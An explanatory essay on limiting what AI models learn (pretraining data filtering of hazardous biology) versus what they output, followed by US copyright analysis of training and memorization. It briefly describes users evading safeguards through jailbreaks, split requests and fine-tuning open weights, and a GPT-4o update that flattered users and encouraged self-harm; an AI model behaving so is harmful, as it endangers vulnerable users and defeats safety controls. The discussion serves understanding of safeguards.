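# Regulating what an AI model learns versus what it outputs

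## Where a model gets its knowledge and where it can be controlled

A large language model is a program that generates text, and most of its knowledge of the world comes from the documents its developer trained it on. Some of those documents contain hazardous knowledge, meaning facts or know-how that could help someone cause mass harm, such as methods for making a biological weapon. A developer who does not want the model to give that kind of help can keep the dangerous documents out of the training data, or can let the model learn from them and then control what information it gives and to whom. Researchers and AI companies disagree about which approach deserves the effort.

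Take a published paper in which virologists report how H5N1 bird flu changed as it spread through the air between laboratory mammals, including the mutations that appeared again and again. The example is close to one that researchers already use. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, has a question about just such mutations, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, list under dual-use virology. (The test's designers kept its questions harmless, as stand-ins for knowledge that is not.)

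The paper is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. A veterinary laboratory could watch for those mutations in infected poultry, while somebody hoping to start a pandemic could try to produce them. Most biology and security knowledge is like this. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a research post from Claude developer Anthropic, gives two examples. Knowledge that helps a researcher develop vaccines can also help someone design a deadly pathogen, and knowledge that helps an engineer patch a software flaw can also help a hacker exploit it.

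The developer can remove the H5N1 paper from the training data, or keep it and block certain answers. The stage at which the developer acts affects how much either choice achieves and how easily the developer can revise it.

### From document to weights

Development starts with data collection, in which the developer gathers text from across the internet, cleans it, removes duplicates and decides what to keep. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists dangerous knowledge, copyright violations and privacy violations among the things this curation can reduce. At this stage the H5N1 paper is still a separate file that the developer can find, read, delete and later restore. Data filtering means removing chosen material at this stage, before the model is trained on it.

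In practice, developers filter the files with software instead of reading them one by one. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, built a two-step filter. Software first searched every document for terms on a blocklist and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the documents. A classifier, a small model trained on expert-labelled examples, then scored the rest, and the team discarded whatever scored above a threshold. A paper on airborne H5N1 would almost certainly contain enough blocklisted terms to reach the classifier, and its score there would determine whether it was kept. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every document with a classifier and tried different thresholds. A stricter threshold removes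 more weapons-related text, but it also starts to remove ordinary chemistry and biology.

Developers have little guidance for deciding where a paper like this one falls. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that no expert-backed guidance existed on which biological data pose meaningful risks, and that some developers had guessed and left viral data out. Even if one developer drops the paper from a dataset, it remains on the journal's website, where the next developer will find it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) therefore proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data before developers collect it, and leave data in almost every other field open.

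If the paper stays in the training data, developers use it in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which produces a base model. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and where it predicts badly, the training algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Afterwards, the paper doesn't exist in the model as a separate item that anyone could delete. Whatever the model learned from it is stored in the same numbers as what it learned from textbooks, news reports and every other paper on influenza.

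A developer can still have some fine control during pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, left documents in the training set but cancelled the learning signal from individual words on the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. With a method like this, a developer doesn't have to discard a whole virology paper because of a few sentences.

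Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers have great difficulty removing it afterwards. Developers may discover a faulty filter on the pretraining data only at the end of a long run, and may then have to train again from scratch, which is a serious problem when a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

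Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of good answers and reward or penalize its own attempts. At this stage they can teach the model to decline when a user asks which mutations helped H5N1 spread through the air. They can also try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge from the model, or at least stop the model from showing it. Post-training takes less computing power than pretraining, so developers can redo it if the refusals turn out too broad or too weak.

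Refusal training changes what the model does with the paper's findings but leaves them in the weights, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges in its own safeguards. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, groups filtering and unlearning under "capability limitation" because both aim to keep a model from possessing harmful knowledge, even though filtering comes before training and unlearning after it.

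Deployment is the last stage, when the developer builds the model into a working system and lets people use it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Output-level safeguards control what a model says or does in use. They include refusal training, which developers carry out before deployment but which governs the model's answers, as well as classifiers that block a question or a draft answer, and limits on who has access. A company could use these tools to withhold the H5N1 mutations from the general public but release them to an influenza laboratory whose identity it has checked. It could also change either group's access later without retraining the model.

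A model can also gain knowledge after deployment. If it has a web-search tool, it can fetch the H5N1 paper during a conversation, even if the developer filtered that paper out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which knew little about the hazardous subject, could still use information on it when it was in the prompt.

### Who holds the weights

Much of this assumes that the developer controls users' access to the model. That isn't true of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, run them and train them further. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes in its definition of such a model a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A closed model stays under the company's control, and users send text in and get text back after whatever hidden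 processing the company applies. Some companies take a middle course and let customers fine-tune a closed model, or train it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have broken safeguards through these services too.

A company that hosts its own model can still correct mistakes after release. It can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, patch faults or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. But it cannot recall copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take such a model down, which will deter casual users, but anyone who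 already has the file can keep it and share it.

Users who have a model's weights can also bypass its output controls. A publisher can supply a classifier with the weights, but a user who runs the model at home can leave the classifier off. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but users can undo it with further training. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering experiments, concludes that suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only where users must go through an interface that the developer monitors.

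A publisher of weights can still decide what the weights contain on the day of release. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), describes filtering harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI similarly cut hacking data before releasing the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the practice environments it uses for reinforcement learning. On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without these measures. The reduction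 was modest, and the filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

Even a decision about the data is not final once the weights are public. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing H5N1 paper, a possibility Axios raises about biological models generally. Researchers can measure a safeguard's tamper resistance, which is how much further training it survives.

Developers have good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can study the model directly, small organizations can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Closed weights can also be stolen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but it cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

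### Three positions

Some people would control only outputs, a position often shortened in policy debates to "outputs, not inputs". They argue largely from dual use. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine student and someone who wants a virus to escape immunity might ask it in identical words, and a model that lacks the knowledge can't help either of them. Wybitul proposes having a classifier assign the answer to a risk category and releasing it only to users with matching credentials, such as a post at a recognized research institution. On this view, deleting the H5N1 paper penalizes all its legitimate readers to hinder a few others, who may be able to have the model look it up anyway. But users get around output controls by inventing respectable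 purposes, splitting a dangerous request into routine technical questions, or finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

People who favor controlling what a model learns argue that safeguards added after pretraining leave the capability in the base model, where an attacker can bring it out. Rathi and Radford describe such safeguards as part of an endless cat-and-mouse game. A jailbreak cannot extract H5N1 findings that the model never learned, and a thief who copies the weights does not get them either. Controlling learning is also most useful to publishers of open weights, who have few other tools. Many of the drawbacks fall on legitimate users. Anthropic calls filtering a blunt instrument because a training run on filtered data yields one model with a fixed set of capabilities, so a company that wants one version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and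 another for the public has to train twice. Some hazardous knowledge may also be too entangled with ordinary science for any filter to separate them cleanly.

Others would both filter training data and control outputs. O'Brien and colleagues advocate filtering, but they argue for several layers of defence because they saw their models use hazardous information from the prompt. Current practice already includes safeguards at each stage. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from a research organization that studies AI governance, covers filtering and post-training, monitoring and access control in deployment, and evaluations before release. The dispute is over how much protection filtering adds. A sceptic can argue that if a company's output controls must be good enough to cope with a paper the model finds by searching, then filtering the same paper from the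 training data does some harm to science and adds little protection. Supporters reply that output controls sometimes fail, and that how much the model knows without looking anything up matters when they do.

### The same paper in copyright law

The H5N1 paper is hazardous and very probably copyrighted. Developers remove infringing documents at the same stage as dangerous ones, often by similar means. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that AI companies avoid revealing details of their pretraining partly because of copyright concerns, which also makes it hard for outsiders to learn what they have filtered for safety.

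Copyright law raises a question similar to the developer's. To train on a paper, a developer has to copy it, and the copyright owner may object to that copying even if the model never repeats a sentence of it. Courts have therefore had to ask whether training a model on a work is itself a wrong, or whether the wrong arises only when the model gives the author's words to a reader. One influential theory treats the training copy as non-expressive use, which means copying for a purpose other than communicating the author's expression to human readers. Under that theory, the law should look mainly at the model's output.

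## Copyright's line between learning from a work and reproducing it

Copyright gives authors control over their expression, meaning the particular way they express something in words, images or another form. It leaves the facts, ideas and methods in their work free for anyone to use. In the United States, this rule is in section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, which denies protection to any idea, process, system, method of operation or discovery, however the author describes it.

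The Supreme Court had drawn the same line nearly a century before Congress passed that section, in *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Charles Selden had published a book explaining a new bookkeeping system, with blank forms for using it. Baker later sold account books with similar forms, and Selden's widow sued. The Court ruled for Baker. Selden's copyright covered the explanation in his book, but only a patent could have stopped others from using the method or printing the forms it required.

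Suppose a nature essay contains this passage:

> The heron waits in the shallows. Nothing moves but the water. Then its neck uncoils, and a tenth of a second later it has caught a fish.

A magazine that printed those sentences without permission would be copying the essayist's expression. A biology student could write this instead:

> Herons hunt by standing still in shallow water. A strike takes about a tenth of a second.

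The student has taken every fact the passage reports about herons and needs no permission, even if the essayist spent weeks timing the birds. In *Feist* (1991), a case about telephone listings, the Supreme Court held that the work of gathering facts does not give anyone a copyright in them.

Some rewriting falls between the magazine and the student. Another writer might change every word but keep the bored clerk, the still water and the missing fish, in that order. A court would ask whether an ordinary reader would find the two versions substantially similar, and the writer could well lose. An exception called merger applies when an idea has only one or two sensible wordings. Courts refuse to protect those wordings, because an author who owned them would in effect own the idea.

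The same rule applies to the H5N1 paper. Its publisher can stop others from reprinting it, but anyone may report the mutations in their own words.

### Fair use

Companies that train AI models copy more than the student does. In *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, the law professor Matthew Sag explains that they typically train models on copies they keep on their own machines, for practical reasons such as removing duplicates, screening out toxic material and retraining the model later. A company that trained on the nature essay would therefore have a word-for-word copy of the heron passage. Sag accepts that making such a copy triggers the author's exclusive right to reproduce the work.

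A developer who copies works without permission usually relies on fair use, a defence in US law that excuses some copying. The judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the original, with factual works getting less protection than imaginative ones; how much of the original the defendant took; and the effect on the market for the original.

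Arguments about purpose usually depend on whether a use is transformative, meaning it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. On Sag's reading of the cases, the rap group 2 Live Crew could parody the song "Oh, Pretty Woman" because the parody posed no risk of replacing the original's expression. The film *Rear Window* added a great deal to the short story it was based on but still needed a licence, because it brought the story's expression to new audiences. In 2023 the Supreme Court confirmed, in a case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, that adding something new does not by itself make a use fair. Sag draws a substitution test from that ruling, under which a use has a stronger claim to be fair the less likely it is to replace the author's original expression.

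### Copying that nobody reads

Sag, in *Non-Expressive Use*, dates the theory of that name to a 2009 article about what the article called copy-reliant technologies, such as search engines. Its argument has three steps:

1. Copyright protects original expression as it reaches people.
2. Some machine copying delivers no expression to any human reader.
3. Such copying should therefore generally be lawful.

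A search engine that copies the heron essay can learn that the words "heron" and "shallows" appear on the same page, and can point a user to that page. Nobody reads the search company's copy, and anyone who wants the essay still has to go to the essayist. Sag calls this a defence of "machines that read for us, rather than to us".

To support the claim that copyright is about communication with people, Sag points to a pattern across rules with separate histories. Authors control public performances and displays of their work, but not private ones. Judges decide whether two works are too similar by taking the viewpoint of an ordinary observer, who is someone receiving the work. When the Supreme Court considered newspaper articles in electronic databases in 2001, it looked at how users saw the articles, not how the computer stored them. Sag adds that courts have generally refused to find infringement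 on the basis of unpublished drafts.

A copyright owner can object that Congress also made reproduction a right in itself. Under the statute, someone who photocopies a whole novel and locks the pages in a drawer has reproduced it, even if nobody ever reads them. Sag doesn't deny this, but places the theory inside fair use, which exists to permit copying that technically reproduces a work but does not threaten the author's control over how its expression reaches the public. This answers the objection, but the theory then becomes advice on how to apply a defence that judges decide case by case, and a judge may think that something else about the copying matters more.

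Sag supports the theory with a line of cases that begins with *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. Its engineers copied the code in Sega's cartridges and translated it into readable form to learn what a cartridge needed to run on the console. Then they wrote their own games. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the copying was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to look for those technical requirements, which copyright did not protect, and had no other way to find them.

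Later courts approved copying on a much larger scale. In 2009, another appeals court let a plagiarism-detection service copy students' essays to compare them with others. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), a group of research libraries had pooled scans of millions of books. Their service let anyone search the collection for a word and listed the pages where it appeared, without showing any of the text. The Second Circuit, in New York, ruled that this was fair use.

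The same court went further in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), because Google did show users some of the text. Its book search displayed snippets of about an eighth of a page, with no more than three for any search. Google also permanently blocked parts of each book and showed no snippets from works such as dictionaries, where a few lines might be all a reader needed. The plaintiffs' researchers spent weeks trying to extract text and recovered only scattered fragments, at most 16% of a book. The court relied on these limits when it ruled for Google. If Google had put the same scans online as complete books, it would almost certainly have lost.

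The cases fit Sag's theory, although Sag acknowledges that the judges didn't use its name. They wrote mostly about transformative purpose, and their rulings also fit a narrower principle that a company may copy works to provide something the originals do not, such as a compatible game or a way to find books. Under this principle, it helps the company that no one reads its copies, but that alone does not excuse the copying. A search engine satisfies both Sag's theory and the narrower principle, so the early cases gave judges little reason to choose between them.

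Under the theory, copying is lawful only if it does, in Sag's words, "not communicate an author's original expression to a new audience". A chatbot could meet this condition while explaining how herons hunt, but not while printing the heron passage on request. Whether developers can meet it depends partly on whether a model has memorized its training data, meaning stored it closely enough to reproduce it, and on whether the model's weights count as a copy.

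Sag offers a framework for judging particular cases and does not claim that generative AI automatically qualifies. The framework also covers whether the developer had lawful access to the works and respected paywalls and opt-outs, what safety measures it adopted, and whether the model's outputs indirectly but systematically substitute for authors' expression. A developer that never reproduces a sentence could therefore still have trouble under it.

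Sag thinks courts should decide copyright claims on principles from copyright law and leave out AI's other effects. A judge who weighed all the costs and benefits of a technology would have to decide whether the chance of AI wiping out humanity was 1% or 0.00001% before ruling on a copyright claim. The judge might also permit training on wildlife photographs to recognize zebras but forbid the same training to recognize human faces. But in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a dispute over software Google copied for its Android phones, the Supreme Court majority held that courts must consider the public benefits that copying will probably produce.

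Japan has written a version of the theory into law. According to Sag, the Japanese Copyright Act permits non-expressive uses unless they unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. Under that condition, lawyers can still argue about substitution and lost sales, as American lawyers do under fair use.

### What a model takes from a work

Search engines and plagiarism detectors use a text to produce information about it, while a generative model uses text to learn how to write. Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* that such models learn from authors' expression as well as from the facts in their works.

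The heron passage shows why this is plausible. The student's plain version would teach a model as much about herons. But because a model learns by predicting text, the essayist's version also gives it practice in comparing an animal to an office worker, putting a short sentence between two longer ones, and ending on an understatement. Developers want their models to write well, so they have reason to value the essayist's version more. Accolade, by contrast, wanted only the technical requirements, and a manual containing them would have served it as well.

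The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress on them, also rejected the argument that training is inherently non-expressive in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), reasoning that language models learn how writers choose and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. In one of the first rulings on generative AI, Judge Vince Chhabria similarly rejected the argument that Meta had used books only for statistics about language. He pointed out that people express ideas through word choice and word order.

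Sag could answer that copyright leaves human readers as free to pick up an author's artistic techniques as to pick up facts. A young writer may study the heron passage and learn to end paragraphs on an understatement, and the essayist has no claim to the result. If people are free to take the technique, it isn't obvious why a machine that takes it has taken anything the author owned. The term "non-expressive" in the name of Sag's theory also refers to what readers receive, and has little to do with what the machine found useful.

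The answer meets Brauneis's objection but weakens the theory's support in the case law. Developers can no longer say, as Accolade could, that they copied protected material only to reach the unprotected material within it, because they copied the essay partly for the quality of its writing. Their defence therefore depends more on what the model does afterwards and on whether readers will treat its writing as a substitute for the essay.

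### Human learners have to pay

Defenders of AI training often compare a model to a student who reads many books and then writes something new. David Atkinson argues in *Unfair Learning* (2025) that every argument for letting AI companies copy works to learn from them applies at least as well to people. Yet the law gives people no such exemption. A student who wants to learn from the heron essay has to buy it, borrow it or find it on a site that offers it legally. The student cannot download a pirated library and defend the copying by promising never to quote from it; if that promise were enough, hardly anyone would need to pay for books.

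Under the theory of non-expressive use, the student's copy differs from the machine's because the student is a reader. The essayist wrote for people, and a pirated copy gives one of them the essay without payment, whereas a machine's copy gives it to nobody. This position is consistent, but some authors will find it hard to accept that a student who downloads one essay to enjoy and learn from would infringe, while a company that downloads every essay ever published to build a commercial product might not.

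Judge William Alsup, of a federal court in California, took a middle position in *Bartz v. Anthropic* on June 23, 2025. He wrote that people may have to pay for access to a text, but that it would be unthinkable to charge them each time they recalled it or drew on it in their own writing. By that reasoning, a company that buys a copy and trains on it is roughly like a student who has bought the book. This addresses Atkinson's point about paying for access, but the comparison may be unsound in other respects. The Copyright Office thought it was, because people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas a developer makes perfect copies and a computer can analyse them almost at once.

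### Pirated books and competing books

In *Bartz*, three authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a central library and used selections to train its Claude models.

Alsup ruled separately on these activities. He found that training was highly transformative and a fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because it replaced a paper copy with a digital one. But he did not excuse the pirated library. Anthropic had kept those files as a general collection, including books it might never use for training, and using some of them lawfully later did not make the piracy lawful. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, and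 Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users. Alsup noted that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

In September 2025, with a trial over the pirated books approaching, Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement for nearly half a million works, or about $3,000 each. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so a verdict could have been many times larger. The settlement covered only past conduct and left authors free to sue over infringing outputs. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling that the training was fair use.

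Two days after that ruling, Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same district. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Meta won on the training claim. Alsup had treated the downloads as a separate wrong, but Chhabria judged them in light of their transformative purpose, which was to train a model. Piracy could still have mattered if the authors had shown, for example, that Meta's downloading helped the pirate libraries operate, but they offered no such evidence. A claim that Meta had also distributed books to others while downloading them remained pending.

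The two judges disagreed more sharply about competition. A model trained on nature essays can produce thousands of new ones. Even if none shares a sentence with the heron essay, together they could make it hard for the essayist to find a publisher. The Copyright Office and others call this market dilution. Under the theory of non-expressive use, most of this dilution is ordinary competition, because the essayist never owned the market for writing about herons and human rivals are free to fill it with original essays.

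Alsup agreed, and thought the authors' complaint was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Chhabria answered that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He thought the harm would vary with the kind of book. A flood of machine-written biographies could badly damage the market for many ordinary ones, he thought, though perhaps not for Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, which readers want because Caro wrote it.

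Chhabria expected market dilution to defeat fair use in many cases, but Meta won because the authors had barely raised the point and had produced no useful evidence for it. They had argued instead that Llama could reproduce their books, but tests designed to extract the text never yielded more than 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta cost them the fees it might have paid for a training licence. Chhabria called that reasoning circular, because an author is owed a fee only if the law already requires a licence. He stressed that the ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

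The Copyright Office had published its report a month earlier, and its view was closer to Chhabria's. It expected training to be transformative in many cases, but fair only in some of them. Fairness would depend on which works a developer used, where it got them, what the model was for and how well the developer controlled its outputs. The Office thought research models that do not reproduce their sources were likely to be fair, but that a company would exceed fair use if it copied vast numbers of works, especially from pirate sites, to sell content that competed with them. It conceded that treating dilution as a harm was new. The report advises courts but does not bind them.

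Chhabria had the stronger argument in the exchange about schoolchildren. Judges deciding fair use must consider effects on the market, and the scale of copying has always been relevant to those effects. But if a model's essay takes nothing that the heron essayist owns, a court that applies the dilution theory and counts the essay's sales against the developer is protecting the essayist from competition in ideas, facts and techniques that section 102(b) leaves free. A supporter of the theory has to explain why the training copy makes that competition unfair when the same essay from a human writer would be fair competition.

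### The appeals court ruling in *ROSS*

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* (September 29, 2026). The case had looked more favourable to the developer, at least under Sag's theory, because ROSS's product never showed users any of the copied text.

ROSS was a small company that built a search engine for lawyers. A user typed a legal question in plain language, and the system returned relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns. To train it, ROSS needed examples of questions with good and bad answers. A contractor wrote some 25,000 memos for this purpose, according to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Each memo contained a question and four to six passages from judicial opinions,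 which the contractor graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant.

The memo writers based thousands of their questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. A headnote is a Westlaw editor's short summary of one point of law in an opinion, with a link to the passage it summarizes. The passages graded "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to. ROSS therefore relied on the editors' wording for its questions and, very often, on their choice of passages for its answers.

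Judge Stephanos Bibas, who heard the case in the District of Delaware, at first left fair use for a jury. In February 2025 he revised that decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. ROSS had argued that its copying was only intermediate because it had turned the headnotes into numerical data that customers never saw, much as Accolade's customers never saw Sega's code. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Bibas rejected the comparison with *Sega* and later software cases and held that ROSS had used the headnotes to build a competitor to Westlaw.

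On appeal, ROSS framed the issue in terms similar to the theory of non-expressive use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists, among the questions before the court, whether fair use protects internal copying to train a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs". Sag counts a brief by copyright professors in this appeal as part of the debate over the theory.

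The Third Circuit first had to decide whether the headnotes could be copyrighted, since they closely follow public judicial opinions. It held that the editors' choices about which point to cover, which facts to include and how to phrase them met copyright's low standard of originality. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes this part of the ruling for mishandling the merger doctrine. There are few ways to summarize a legal rule accurately in a sentence or two, so there is a real danger that a publisher who owns the summary will gain some control over the rule. However, the court left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's exact words would qualify for protection.

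In its fair use analysis, the court gave little weight to the fact that ROSS didn't show the headnotes to users. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes Montgomery-Reeves, who called training "an intermediate step" that "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But the court considered the use "minimally transformative at best", because Westlaw used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law and ROSS used them to build a product that did the same.

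The court also explained why earlier cases did not help ROSS, according to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), a consultant's detailed account of the opinion. Google's book search had a different purpose from reading and could lead users to buy the books, whereas ROSS wanted its customers to leave Westlaw, and some law firms did. Accolade had needed to copy Sega's code to reach the parts that copyright did not protect. ROSS already had ten million free opinions to write its questions from and used the headnotes because it was quicker, which the court did not accept as a reason: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

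The remaining factors did not change the outcome. The headnotes were largely factual, which helped ROSS slightly. ROSS pointed out that it had copied only a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each one as a complete work and found that ROSS had taken more than it needed. Brinsa reports that the court ruled for Thomson Reuters on market harm because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. Bibas also counted harm to a potential market for training data, a kind of loss that both California judges refused to consider.

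*ROSS* is hard to reconcile with the third step of Sag's argument, at least as a general rule, because the copying was unlawful even though the outputs contained none of Westlaw's expression. In April 2026 the same court, the Third Circuit, held that UpCodes, a website that publishes building codes, had probably made fair use of technical standards that governments had written into law, even though it showed them to readers word for word. As the law firm Sterne Kessler explains, the court found that telling people what the law is was a distinct purpose, and that the standards' owner had failed to prove that the site took its market. In both cases the court paid more attention to the product's purpose and its effect on the owner's sales than to whether protected words reached a reader.

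A supporter of the theory can reply that *ROSS* was an unusual case. The company did not need the headnotes, openly set out to replace their owner, and sold almost the same service. Few general-purpose chatbots have that relationship to any one of the millions of works in their training data. The heron essayist would struggle to show that a developer built its chatbot to replace nature essays. A legal publisher or a news organization might have less trouble if customers used to pay it for answers that the chatbot now gives.

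The court did not say how its reasoning would apply to generative AI products. Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, because it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. AI companies can use that distinction to argue that a model which writes new text has a much more transformative purpose than a rival search engine. Copyright owners can use it to argue that new text competes with their work more broadly than a search engine could, and that a generative model, unlike ROSS's, might also reproduce the originals.

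The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not in California, where *Bartz* and *Kadrey* arose. Authors, news outlets, music labels and others have filed dozens of suits against technology companies (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Madigan, writing for a group that represents copyright owners, expects the decision's reasoning to apply to those suits (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Lawyers told Law360 that they expected litigants to test it there almost immediately (*3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

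## When the trained model itself counts as a copy

The theory of non-expressive use deals with a work when a developer copies it for training and again when a reader may get some of it back from the finished model. Between those two points, the developer has only the model's weights. If the weights record only general patterns of language, there is little reason for copyright law to cover them. But researchers and litigants have recovered song lyrics, newspaper articles and nearly complete novels from models, which is hard to explain unless the works were somehow in the weights.

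Copyright owners have therefore started to make claims about the weights themselves. Andrés Guadamuz, an intellectual property scholar, explains why in TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization*. If courts accept that training is lawful, the owners' next best argument is that the trained model is an infringing copy, so anyone who releases the model is distributing that copy.

### What counts as memorization

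*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines memorization for lawyers. Under its definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece.

Suppose a model was trained on the heron essay. If it can explain that a heron strikes in about a tenth of a second, it has learned a fact, and nobody could rebuild the essayist's sentences from that. If it writes "in the shallows", it has matched three words that thousands of other writers have used. If it can write out the whole passage with only "waits" changed to "stands", it has memorized the passage.

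Real cases often involve small changes like that one. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its complaint included long extracts from the newspaper's investigation of the city's taxi industry that GPT-4 had reproduced almost word for word. In one sentence, GPT-4 dropped "signature" from "signature yellow cabs".

Most of what a model learns is patterns drawn from many texts, which it applies to text it has never seen. Cooper and Grimmelmann regard memorization as different from this generalization only in degree. All useful models encode features of their training data, and some of those features are so specific that they amount to the text itself.

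OpenAI responded to the *Times* by calling the newspaper's prompts misuse, which implied that the user had caused any copying. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a model memorizes text during training, so the text is already in the model before anyone prompts it. They use "extraction" for cases where a user deliberately gets the model to produce memorized text, and "regurgitation" for cases where the model produces it regardless of what the user intended.

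### How much of a book the weights hold

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 14 open-weight models had memorized of 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have trained on. For overlapping passages throughout each book, the researchers calculated the probability that a model, given the start of the passage, would reproduce the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1%.

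Even the threshold rate of one success in a thousand is strong evidence that the model has stored the passage, because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. A model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time. At 50% per token, it would succeed about once in a quadrillion attempts.

By this measure, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a near-perfect copy of the whole book. Every version of the older Llama 1 had memorized a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, but the 30-billion-parameter version was the most likely to reproduce it, doing so in about 35% of attempts.

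The tests in *Kadrey*, by contrast, recovered only short snippets of the plaintiffs' books from Llama. Both findings can be right, because memorization varies so much between books and between models. Repetition probably explains part of the variation, since a famous novel appears online in many copies and quotations, but Cooper and colleagues say researchers do not fully understand why models memorize some texts and not others.

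The variation causes trouble for both sides in court. A company can't truthfully say that its model contains only abstract correlations if the model can reproduce a novel. Authors will find it harder to sue as a class, because proof that a model memorized Rowling's books is weak evidence that it memorized anyone else's. Each author needs evidence about a particular book in a particular model, which studies of average memorization rates don't provide.

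### Whether stored text makes the weights a copy

The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the aid of a machine. A DVD qualifies even though people need a player to watch the film. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work qualifies too. Its weights are stored on a drive as a stable file, and the right software can use them to produce a near-exact copy of the work. The text must have been in the file, they write, because "there is nowhere else it could be." They take no position on whether such a copy infringes, and a developer could still argue that it is fair use.

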